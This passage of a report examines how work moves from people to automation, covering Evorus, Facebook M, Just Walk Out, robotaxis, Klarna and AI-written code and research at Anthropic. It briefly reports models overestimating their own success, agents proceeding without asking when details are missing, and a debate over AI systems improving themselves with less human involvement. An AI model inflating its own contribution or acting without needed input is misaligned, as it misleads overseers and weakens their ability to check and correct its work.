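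Training can also make a model better at asking. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for finding gaps and asking relevant questions. It asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes a test of models that work with images. Two small models were trained with a higher reward for a correct answer than for asking, so that they would ask only when stuck. They beat all 22 models in the original test but still got fewer than 40% of the tasks right. In HiL-Bench, the reward relied on a list of every gap, which people had drawn up in advance. A live help desk has no such list, so its employees would have to go back over the requests the system completed to find the questions it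 should have asked.

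## Services built to replace their own human staff: Evorus, Facebook M and cashierless shops

Premise 4 is that coverage rises steadily with no loss of quality, because the cases a system passes to people supply the examples it lacked. Simulations are weak evidence for or against this, since the outcome depends on what real customers ask for and how much the staff cost. Three services have tried this approach with real customers. Evorus, a research system, and M, Facebook's assistant, relied heavily on people at first, and their builders expected to need fewer over time. Amazon's Just Walk Out shops used cameras in place of cashiers and employed people to check what the cameras had recorded.

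### How Evorus worked

Evorus grew out of Chorus, a chat assistant in which people wrote almost everything. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2017) describes how Chorus worked. When a user sent a message through Google Hangouts, Chorus recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers all saw the same conversation, and each could propose a reply or vote for someone else's. Once a reply had enough votes, Chorus sent it to the user as if from a single assistant. In the first month, 59 users held 320 conversations averaging about 11 minutes, on any subject they liked. Chorus is evidence that several people can hold one useful conversation between them, which Ought's 2017 proposal relied on.

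The usual way to automate such a service is to collect conversations, train a replacement, and switch over once it can do the whole job. Until then, the operator pays for every conversation and can't test the replacement on users. *Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) instead added programs to the group of workers. A program could propose a reply or vote on one, and a weak program did little harm because the human workers could ignore it.

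Evorus counted an upvote as 1 and a downvote as −0.5, and it sent a proposed reply when the reply's total reached 0.4 times the number of active workers. Each proposal automatically received an upvote from the worker who made it. With five workers the threshold was 2, so a reply needed one more upvote. With two workers it was 0.8, so the automatic upvote was enough. Whenever Evorus sent a reply, the other proposals expired, so that nobody could approve an answer to an earlier question.

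Evorus had three routes to automation. One was to add existing chatbots and learn which to call. For each user message, it estimated how likely each bot was to give a usable reply:

$$P(\text{bot} \mid \text{message}) \approx P(\text{bot}) \times \text{similarity},$$

where the similarity is between the new message and those the bot had already answered successfully. The first factor is the bot's general record:

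$$P(\text{bot}) = \frac{\text{accepted replies} + 24.9}{\text{user messages since it joined} + 83}.$$

A new bot's estimate therefore started at 0.30 and fell to 0.19 if workers accepted 10 of its replies over the next 100 user messages. Evorus called the bot with the highest estimate and a random one from further down the list, which gave bots with a poor start more chances.

Evorus also reused old answers. It began with 3,814 user messages from Chorus, each paired with up to five replies that workers had approved. For each new message, it looked for the earlier messages closest in meaning and proposed a reply that had followed one of them. This needed no retraining, and the stock of answers grew with every conversation.

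The last route was to automate the voting. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,682 messages that workers had approved and 674 that they had voted down. It recognised 98% of the good messages but only 13% of the bad ones, so they let it vote for replies but not against them. They then used the workers' bonus points to decide how confident it had to be before voting. A correct automatic vote saved 600 points. A wrong one lost 889 on average, because it could send a poor reply to the user and earn bonuses for the workers behind it. The best threshold by this estimate was 0.65, and they chose 0.7 to be a little safer.

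### What happened when people used it

The deployment ran from March to September 2017, with 80 participants and 281 conversations. In 129 of these, the researchers switched automation off to get a baseline. Another 113 came from a first phase with four chatbots and the voting program. Only 39 came from the final phase of about two weeks, when Evorus also learned which chatbots to call, and only a random half of those used any automation.

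| Average | Automation off | First phase |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages per conversation | 8.73 | 9.90 |
| Workers' messages per conversation | 12.98 | 13.58 |
| Chatbots' messages per conversation | 0 | 1.93 |
| Human upvotes per message sent to the user | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Cost per message sent to the user | $0.211 | $0.142 |

The chatbots wrote 12.4% of the replies that users received, human upvotes per reply fell by 13.8%, and the cost per reply fell by about a third. (The 2018 paper misprints the number of chatbot messages; Huang (2019), in *On Automating Conversations*, gives the correct one.)

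However, the workers sent slightly more messages per conversation than they had without the chatbots, so some of the automated replies may have added to the human ones rather than replaced them. Because the conversations were also longer, the cost per conversation fell by a fifth, from about $2.74 to $2.20, which was less than the fall in cost per message. These comparisons are rough, because the length of conversations varied widely and the two phases took place in different months.

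In the first phase, workers accepted 72% of the replies that people proposed and 31% to 42% of those from each chatbot. Filler Bot, the most successful chatbot, ignored the conversation and chose at random from 13 stock phrases such as "Thanks" and "Is there anything else I can help you with?" Some of the 12.4% therefore consisted of the easiest kind of reply to automate. In the final phase, when a chatbot's reply needed two human votes, the bot that reused old answers had the best record.

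The final phase comes closest to testing whether the automated share grows. Evorus now called two chatbots every 10 seconds instead of one every 30, which meant up to six times as many proposals. Yet chatbots wrote only 13.25% of the replies in the automated conversations, hardly more than before. The stricter voting rule probably held the share down. It also took up more of the workers' attention, with each message now receiving 1.90 human upvotes on average. Two weeks was very little time for learning, and Evorus still picked the new weather bot for only 47% of messages about the weather and the new restaurant bot for only 20% of messages about restaurants.

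Huang and colleagues concluded that automation had not compromised quality. They had eight workers rate each of 54 conversations with automated replies and 46 without, on a scale of 1 to 5. Satisfaction and comfort were each 0.1 higher with automation, but clarity was lower (3.74 against 4.04), as was responsiveness (3.52 against 3.88). With samples this small, all of these differences could be noise, but a real loss of clarity can't be ruled out. In the final phase, average satisfaction was 4.50 among four users of automated conversations and 4.00 among nine users of the others, but these are too few answers to support a conclusion.

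Evorus automated some of the steps within each case, but a person still wrote or approved every reply, so it handled no case entirely on its own. Starting this way is more gradual than handing over whole cases, but the saving is limited while someone has to read every conversation.

Over two years, more than 420 people used Chorus and its automated successor, Evorus, in over 2,200 conversations, and Huang describes which ones were hard to automate. Negotiations were one example, because people negotiate over salaries, houses and second-hand goods, and a method that picks chatbots by subject would struggle to tell when to call a negotiating bot. Open-ended questions, such as which school to go to, were a deeper problem. Evorus learned from agreement among workers, and they disagreed about the best reply to these questions, so it had no clear target.

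### Facebook M

Facebook tried the same idea with its own contractors. It announced M on 26 August 2015 (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Meet M, Facebook’s personal assistant that lives inside Messenger*). Users could ask for almost anything, and M booked restaurants, bought plane tickets, argued with cable companies and sent parrots to a newsroom.

BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* reports that M was supposed to learn from contractors, who either sent the reply its software had drafted or wrote a better one. The contractors also made phone calls and did research, and Facebook kept a record of that work. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* reports that Alex Lebrun, whose language-software company Facebook had bought, told Wired, "Everything the trainers do, we record every step". M's records were therefore close to the step-by-step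 traces that premise 1 requires, and Facebook had some of the best machine-learning researchers in the world to train models on them.

The plan depended on the automated share rising fast. Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* reported that a few dozen trainers were serving a few hundred users, roughly one trainer for every ten users. Serving all 700 million Messenger users at that ratio would have taken about 70 million trainers, but David Marcus, who ran Messenger, expected to employ thousands.

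Facebook's researchers first thought that M would need tens of thousands of requests before it could book a restaurant without help. According to a source quoted in The Information's *Behind Facebook’s Messenger Missteps*, they later raised the estimate to many millions. If M had 2,000 users and each booked a table every week, it would receive about 100,000 requests a year and take nearly 50 years to collect five million. A larger test would have supplied the examples sooner, but Facebook would have had to pay people to handle most of the requests in the meantime.

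By April 2017, M's leader, Laurent Landowski, was saying that the project could take much longer. "Sometimes we say this is three years, or five years," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Big Medium. "But maybe it's 10 years or more."

In January 2018 Facebook announced that M would close on the 19th. It told The Register that it had learned a lot, but would not explain the closure or say how many people had staffed the service (*Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M*, 2018). The best-known figure for M's progress is one anonymous insider's estimate that automation never passed 30%. Its meaning depends on how M worked, which news reports describe differently. BuzzFeed News reported that contractors reviewed the software's drafts before they went out, which would mean M handled no requests alone. MIT Technology Review reported that people took over only when the software could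 not work out what the user wanted, so 30% could be the share of requests M handled alone.

Reports of M's size also conflict. Quartz and The Register both put it at about 2,000 users, while another account gives 10,000 by April 2017. The reports may have counted different groups, such as people with access and people who used M, but either figure is tiny next to Messenger's total users.

The part that survived was a much simpler version, which Facebook released to all its American users in April 2017. It ran without human help and offered suggestions inside ordinary conversations. Opus Research (2017) lists its six abilities: suggesting stickers, helping with payments, sharing a location, coordinating plans, starting a poll and hailing a ride. It still made odd mistakes. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) reports that M suggested making dinner plans while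 a CNNMoney journalist was discussing a novel about bloodless corpses.

M therefore reached full automation, but only after Facebook had cut the job down to six predictable tasks. Narrowing the job is a common way to bring the human share of the work to zero, and a coverage figure alone does not show when this has happened.

### Just Walk Out

The system in Amazon's Just Walk Out shops had a narrower task than M. It had to work out from video what each customer had taken. Customers left without stopping at a till and received the bill afterwards. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, more than 1,000 remote employees labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system failed.

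Figures that The Information had reported earlier drew attention in April 2024, when news broke that Amazon was dropping the system from its own grocery stores. Retail Insight Network quotes the reporter as saying that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022, far above Amazon's internal target of 20 to 50. Amazon disputed this, saying in a statement quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review* that staff may check "a small minority of shopping visits" where the system cannot determine with complete confidence what someone bought.

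Both claims could be partly true. Some reports described the figure as 700 of every 1,000 sales, but 700 reviews need not mean 700 different sales, since a large basket might need several. Reviewing video to produce training examples is also different from correcting a customer's bill. If most of the reviews were for training, the system could have completed most sales alone and still needed a large staff to improve it. Outsiders can't tell, because Amazon did not publish the breakdown. The figure is also for a single date, while premise 4 is about how the number of reviews changed over time. However, The Information reported that Amazon had failed to improve the system as quickly as it expected.

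Sources also disagree about why Amazon retreated. Retail Insight Network blames the amount of labelling. Tony Hoggett, the Amazon executive in charge of its grocery stores, said that people buying many items wanted to see their total before the receipt arrived. Amazon switched to a trolley that shows a running bill, but kept using the cameras in smaller shops. In Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*, Jon Jenkins of Amazon's cloud business says that the company was "pushing hard" on them there and would open more locations in 2024 than ever before. Amazon was also licensing the system to other retailers. Small shops probably suit it better because they stock fewer products and customers take fewer things at once.

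### Why coverage stalls

All three services met many kinds of request or situation, and most kinds were rare. Suppose the help desk gets 1,000 requests a day of 10,000 different kinds, and that these follow a *Zipf distribution*, in which the second commonest kind is half as frequent as the commonest, the third a third as frequent, and so on. A system that has mastered the $m$ commonest kinds can then cover

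$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{m}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{10{,}000}}$$

of all requests. The sum on the bottom is about 9.79. Suppose also that the system needs 50 examples to master a kind.

| Kinds mastered | Coverage | How often the rarest of them comes up | Time to collect 50 examples of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 10 times a day | 5 days |
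| 100 | 53% | Once a day | 7 weeks |
| 1,000 | 76% | Every 10 days | 16 months |
| 10,000 | 100% | Every 14 weeks | 13 years |

The manager would see coverage reach 30% in the first week and 53% within two months. Extending a straight line through those two points would greatly overestimate later coverage, because each further gain of about 23 points takes ten times as long as the last. Growth slows this way even though, in this example, the system learns perfectly and employees record every request it passes to them.

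Requests also go out of date. Suppose each kind lasts two years, until a new product or policy replaces it with another that is equally common. The system learns the most common kinds within days and can use what it learned for almost two years. It takes 16 months to learn the 1,000th most common kind, which leaves eight months of use. Kinds rarer than about the 1,500th go out of date before the system learns them. In the long run, the system answers an average of about 70% of requests, and employees answer the other 300 a day indefinitely.

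Halving the number of examples needed would raise this ceiling only to 77%. Having ten times as many customers would raise it to 93%, because examples of every kind would arrive ten times as fast. Size therefore helps, but a service that begins with mostly human labour, as M did, has to pay people to serve all those customers before it gets the benefit.

The other solution is to accept fewer kinds of request. Microsoft's Calendar.help also combined software with crowd workers, but it only scheduled meetings. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) reports that the crowd's work gave it a steady supply of training data, and that its technology grew well beyond the hybrid design. This is only one case, but it fits the calculation, because a few hundred ways of asking for a meeting are much easier to cover than everything a person might ask an assistant.

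The calculation is an illustration, and real requests may not follow a Zipf distribution. Its most doubtful assumption is that each kind of request has to be learned separately, since an employee who knows how to replace a lost book does not need 50 more examples to replace a lost lamp.

### What language models change

Language models greatly weaken that assumption. A model trained on a large part of the written record can already follow a request to book a table or replace a lamp, and it may need only a short instruction or one example to learn how a particular shop does it. If the help-desk system needed one example of each kind instead of 50, its long-run coverage would be nearly 99% under the same assumptions. The obstacle Facebook's researchers described, needing millions of requests to learn a single task, is mostly gone.

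Some requests would still be hard to automate, because they depend on facts about the shop that can't be learned from general reading. An employee may know which courier loses parcels or which exceptions her manager allows. Suppose a fifth of the kinds of request are like this, spread evenly over common and rare ones, and still take 50 examples each. Coverage would then settle at about 93%, leaving roughly 70 requests a day for a much smaller staff than the old system needed.

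Mistakes are also harder to catch when the system writes better. When a user asked Evorus about the new iPhone, a chatbot replied that there was no iPhone 7, and a worker then told the user that some automatic replies did not make sense. A language model's wrong answer is more likely to be fluent and relevant, so a reviewer has to check the facts, not just the wording. Agents also often continue without asking when a detail is missing, as they did in HiL-Bench. Part of the difficulty has therefore moved from premise 4 to premise 3. A service can reach high coverage quickly by letting the system answer everything, and find out later which answers were wrong.

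Researchers still treat a mix of software and people as the normal design for customer support. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) calls customer support the canonical example of a service in which a chatbot answers first and passes unresolved requests to a person. The paper is a mathematical treatment of how to route requests and allocate limited staff, so it does not measure how many requests today's models can complete. It concludes that replacing people entirely is often undesirable, citing studies in which customers' satisfaction depended on trust, privacy and how the chatbot behaved when it failed. These reasons for keeping some human staff would apply even if software could handle every rare request. A customer whose refund has gone missing may want to talk to a person even if the software would have found it.

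## Handovers under way in driving, customer service and software

Evorus kept people in every conversation, and M ran without them only after Facebook had cut its job down to six tasks. Software has since taken over much more of the work in three fields. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, chatbots answer most customers at some companies, and programming agents write most of the new code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These are the best current tests of premise 4, the claim that coverage rises steadily with no loss of quality. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which also decide what to count.

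### Miles between interventions

Self-driving cars learn partly from records of human driving. Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained one such system, *ChauffeurNet*, on 30 million examples of expert driving, about 60 days' worth, and found that plain behavioural cloning still could not handle complex traffic. Their remedy included adding artificial examples in which the car had drifted off its path, much as DAgger collects examples of a learner's own mistakes.

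Safety drivers, who sat behind the wheel during tests and took over when the car seemed about to make a mistake, supplied a second record. California made companies report these takeovers, known as disengagements, and the average distance between them became the usual measure of progress. Evans, in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, compared the figures for 2015 and 2016. Mercedes's average rose from 1.8 miles to 2.0, Nissan's from 14 to 246, and Google's from 1,244 to 5,128. Google's project then became Waymo, and its average kept rising. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019), the next from Claims Journal (2020) and the last from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021).

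| Year | Google/Waymo, miles per intervention |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |

This looks a lot like the rise that premise 4 predicts. The distance grew every year and reached 24 times its 2015 value, although yearly gains ranged from 9% to more than 300%.

But the measure is a poor guide to whether a car can operate without a driver. Robohub calls it messy because different teams report different things, and Claims Journal notes that the companies themselves question its value. A company can also improve its average by testing on easier roads. Cruise, a rival backed by General Motors, came close to Waymo in 2019 (12,221 miles) and 2020 (28,520). In October 2023, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding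 the robotaxi service the following year.

The average can also fall. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, points out that the delivery and robotaxi company Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have got worse, or the company may have tested it in harder conditions.

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the state's vehicle regulator (California DMV, 2026). In April, the regulator announced rules that changed what these companies must report (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it explains that companies had been reporting many routine takeovers with no bearing on safety. A takeover now counts only if the test driver responds to a fault that keeps the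 system from driving reliably. Companies must also report stopped vehicles and hard braking, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The new figures will probably be a better measure of safety, but they can't extend the series that began in 2015.

Learning from interventions also gets more expensive as a system improves, because someone has to watch the uneventful stretches in between. Evans works out the cost for an experiment with the video game Pong. A person watched a program learn the game and blocked any move that counted as a catastrophe. A second program, the Blocker, learned from those decisions and then took over the watching. It prevented every attempted catastrophe over ten million frames of play, though it also blocked some safe moves. Suppose the Blocker needs $N$ examples of a catastrophe, one turns up in every $\rho$ observations,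 and each observation takes the person $t$ seconds. The human time is then

$$t \times \rho \times N.$$

In the experiment, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation ($t$), there was one catastrophe every 166 observations ($\rho$), and 120 examples were collected ($N$), which took a little over four hours. Catastrophes became much rarer once the program was trained. At one in 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A safety driver faces the same problem. In a car that goes 30,000 miles between disengagements, she would have to ride for 1,000 hours at 30 miles an hour to record one.

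### The people who answer a driverless car

Driverless services avoid most of this cost because nobody has to watch each car. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question to remote workers. One of them may suggest a path around the obstacle, but the car keeps driving itself and its software determines whether to follow the suggestion. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time in February 2026. They served 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

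That is about 43 cars per worker. Seventy workers on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for 200,000 hours a week. The remote staff therefore worked about six hours for every hundred hours of driving, while an ordinary taxi service would need at least a hundred hours of work.

This doesn't tell us how often the cars ask for help. If each question took 30 seconds and the workers were always busy, they could answer 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles the cars drive, but they could also be idle for most of their shifts. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies for the rate, and all seven refused, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

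In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Interiano replied for a driverless-truck company that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that its rate changes too quickly for past figures to be useful. Waymo treated the numbers as trade secrets but claimed that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. The first claim, if true, supports premise 4, but an outsider can't tell whether the rate fell by a tenth or by nine tenths, or whether it is still falling.

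Interiano also describes how Aurora records each session in which a worker helps a truck, then reviews the recordings to improve its product. This is close to the learning loop that premise 4 requires.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control over its cars than Waymo does. Tesla told Markey that, as a last resort, these staff may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

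A car that defers to a person, as premise 3 requires, can still make a bad decision if the person is wrong. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites a finding by federal investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

Waymo also needs people for work that taxi drivers used to do between trips. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that about 70 people staff each Waymo depot, parking and charging the cars, collecting their data and cleaning up after passengers. One contractor's employee in the San Francisco area earned $29 an hour. The estimate of six hours per hundred excludes these workers, the mechanics and the professional drivers who test new software.

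### Record ridership and a freeway ban

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, a record after a slow summer. Its cars now drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, so mileage overstates how much useful transport the service provides.

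Waymo has pulled back from freeway driving twice. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company started carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. California barred the company's driverless cars from all its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets, but its cars still use ordinary streets.

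CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other trouble over the previous year, including flooded streets, school buses, a power outage and the Fourth of July fireworks. Uncommon situations like these keep coverage below 100% in the Zipf example. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. Even if that is right, the cars handled construction zones badly enough for the regulator to call them an "imminent hazard".

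Waymo's cars all run the same software, which may be why three of them drove into the same closed road, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another. A flaw can affect a whole fleet at once, but so can a repair or a ban. The ban was also easy to put in place, because passengers could take a slower route or find a human driver, and Waymo could keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Premise 5, that people can take the work back, is easy to meet while most people still drive.

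### Why a gradual improvement can remove a job suddenly

Tesla's handover has been much more abrupt. Its driving software learns largely from video recorded by customers' cars. The company opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the monitors appeared to have gone. Tesla claimed 380,000 miles without a monitor in late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

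Tesla's registered fleet grew even faster. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 cars on the Texas register of automated vehicles in late May and 1,302 on 10 November. A week later it had 1,507, against Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla closely, cautions that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. At its February rate, Waymo drives a million miles in less than two days.

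The software may have improved gradually while the staffing changed suddenly. A safety monitor has to be in the car for the whole trip, whether they step in once every 100 miles or once every 10,000. Human work per trip therefore stays the same through years of improvement, then falls sharply when the company decides the monitor can leave. A smooth rise in miles per intervention gives monitors little warning of when that will happen.

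A help desk is different because its requests are separate. If the system learns to handle 10% more of them, the shop needs about 10% fewer employee hours that month. Jobs that consist of continuous watching are therefore more likely to disappear all at once than jobs made up of many separate cases.

### Customer service: Klarna and the people it hired back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported one of the fastest handovers in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

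Klarna's AI assistant went from handling no customer service chats to handling two-thirds of them in about a month. OpenAI's model could already hold a conversation, so Klarna mainly had to give it access to the company's own information and rules. This kind of handover skips most of the gradual stage in premise 4.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely on flexible hours, so that a customer could always reach a person. The chatbot kept its work, although many reports called the change a reversal. In November 2025 Klarna put the chatbot's output at the equivalent of 853 agents, more than when the rehiring began. The company seems to have misjudged how many people the remaining third of the work needed, and how good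 they had to be.

The two-thirds figure may also include customers who gave up in frustration, because a chat usually counts as automated if no human agent joins it. Klarna's fall in repeat enquiries is some evidence that this was uncommon, since a customer with an unsolved problem would probably write again. But Klarna chose and published these measures itself.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia retreated further. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. If the union was right, the bank had mistaken the calls the bot answered for a reduction in the total work.

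Surveys suggest that large cuts were less common than the announcements implied. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% said AI had led them to cut staff. Some companies use software that suggests replies to human agents, as in a well-known study of a call centre. This can raise the agents' output, but the software doesn't complete any case alone. Other companies may be using AI to answer more customers with the same staff.

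Evidence that employers regret AI-related redundancies is weaker. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders across many industries in 2025. It found that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies, which is about one in five of everyone surveyed. But leaders who regret a redundancy may not have rehired anyone, and Orgvue has a commercial interest in the result because its customers are companies worried about making this mistake.

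### Programming: most of the code, much less of the work

Programming agents first learn from code that people have posted online. This record is huge, but it consists mostly of finished programs and shows little of how people wrote them. Developers then have the agents write programs and train them further based on whether the programs pass tests.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put Claude's share of the company's merged code (code that has passed its checks and become part of the shared software) at more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Headlines differed on the figure, from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The Next Web adds that Claude Code makes 2.6 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week on the code-sharing site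 GitHub, 4.5% of all public commits there.

These figures measure output, so a line of code counts as Claude's no matter how much an engineer had to instruct or correct it, and whether or not the feature was useful. If a person has to approve each change, coverage in the strict sense is zero, as it was in Airbnb's pilot, no matter how much of the code the software writes.

Anthropic reports that its engineers' slowest step is now reviewing code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

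$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose an engineer spends 60% of the time on a change writing code and the other 40% reviewing it, discussing it and deciding what to build. If Claude makes the writing ten times faster, the whole change gets done about 2.2 times faster. Even if the writing took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times.

Reviewers therefore have more code to read and, unless they wrote the instructions, know less about why it looks as it does. The company can hire more reviewers, have them read less carefully, or have another model review the code. The last two options would get more code reviewed without showing that it was good enough to go without a human check.

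### AI doing AI research

Research is a harder test than programming because someone has to decide which question to ask and whether the answer is any good. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which still means working under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. The index would be too high if those models overestimated Claude's contribution, and the models in Kaddour and colleagues' tests did overestimate their own chances of success.

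Even if the ratings are accurate, the jump may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because the index counts each project as either led by Claude or not. If the cut-off for leading were 60% of the work, and Claude went from doing 40% of a typical project to 70% over a year, the index would stay near zero for most of the year and then rise quickly as projects crossed the cut-off. That would resemble the departure of Tesla's safety monitors. The share of merged code adds up individual lines, so a cut-off is less likely to make it jump, yet it still rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in little over a year.

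Agents have improved most at research tasks that come with a clear test of success. Anthropic's example is CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR can measure. But in ordinary use, Claude still succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, according to Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026.

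OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of those successful tasks alone, and an even smaller share of all attempted tasks, because the count excludes failures.

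In the most direct independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two of the questions, and the researchers who wrote those two papers rejected both results. A repeat of one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had already answered the same questions, which made them well informed but possibly hard to satisfy. Still, the outcome fits the rest of the evidence, which shows that agents can run experiments at a speed and scale few people could match, but their finished results don't yet reliably persuade a specialist.

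In both cases, a company would have recorded full automation if it measured only the engineering, and none if it measured accepted results. This gap is larger than the one between Waymo's miles and its passengers' miles, and it is probably typical of work in which the hard part is judging quality.

### Should the aim be to remove people from research?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, argue for *co-improvement*, in which developers build AI specifically to do research alongside people, over *self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves itself with nobody involved. People and AI would choose problems together, build the tests, design and run experiments, and analyse the errors. Companies would measure how well a model collaborates and train it to do better, as they have already done for programming.

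Weston and Foerster argue that a team of people and current models should find the next AI breakthrough sooner than either would alone, because they are good at different things. Past breakthroughs usually needed new data and new methods together, and researchers went down many dead ends before they found the right combination. Weston and Foerster also think working together is safer, because people who take part at every stage can notice that the research is heading somewhere harmful and change its direction. A system that works alone might pursue "solving AI" in a way that leaves out what people need. They also want researchers to become more capable, which would not happen if researchers only received the finished results.

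The case for full automation starts from the limits of human data and human time. In an essay on "the era of experience", cited by Weston and Foerster, David Silver and Richard Sutton expect AI systems to learn mostly from what happens when they act. Such systems could design and run their own experiments in fields such as medicine and materials science, and might discover things that appear in no human record. They could also work around the clock in thousands of copies. Requiring a person to approve each step would slow all of them down, as Anthropic's reviewers already slow down its programming. Silver and Sutton concede that this autonomy gives people fewer opportunities to intervene and so requires a high level of trust.

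Weston and Foerster's argument from speed holds only while people contribute something the models lack. They expect AI to surpass people at every measurable task eventually, and accept that their own programme would probably end with a system able to improve itself. For now, OpenAI's intervention rate and the rejected papers support them, because people are still rescuing agents and spotting weak results. If people were no longer needed for this, only the arguments from safety and from human learning would remain, and keeping people involved would slow the work down. They report no experiment comparing a mixed team with an autonomous one.

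An Anthropic essay describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. In the second, people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this path. In the third, AI systems go on to improve themselves. A developer that wanted to stay on the second path could fall behind rivals that did not. Anthropic similarly argues that if one laboratory paused alone, that would mostly change which one led. The Next Web reports that Anthropic proposes a way for several laboratories in different countries to slow down or pause together and to verify that the others have done so.

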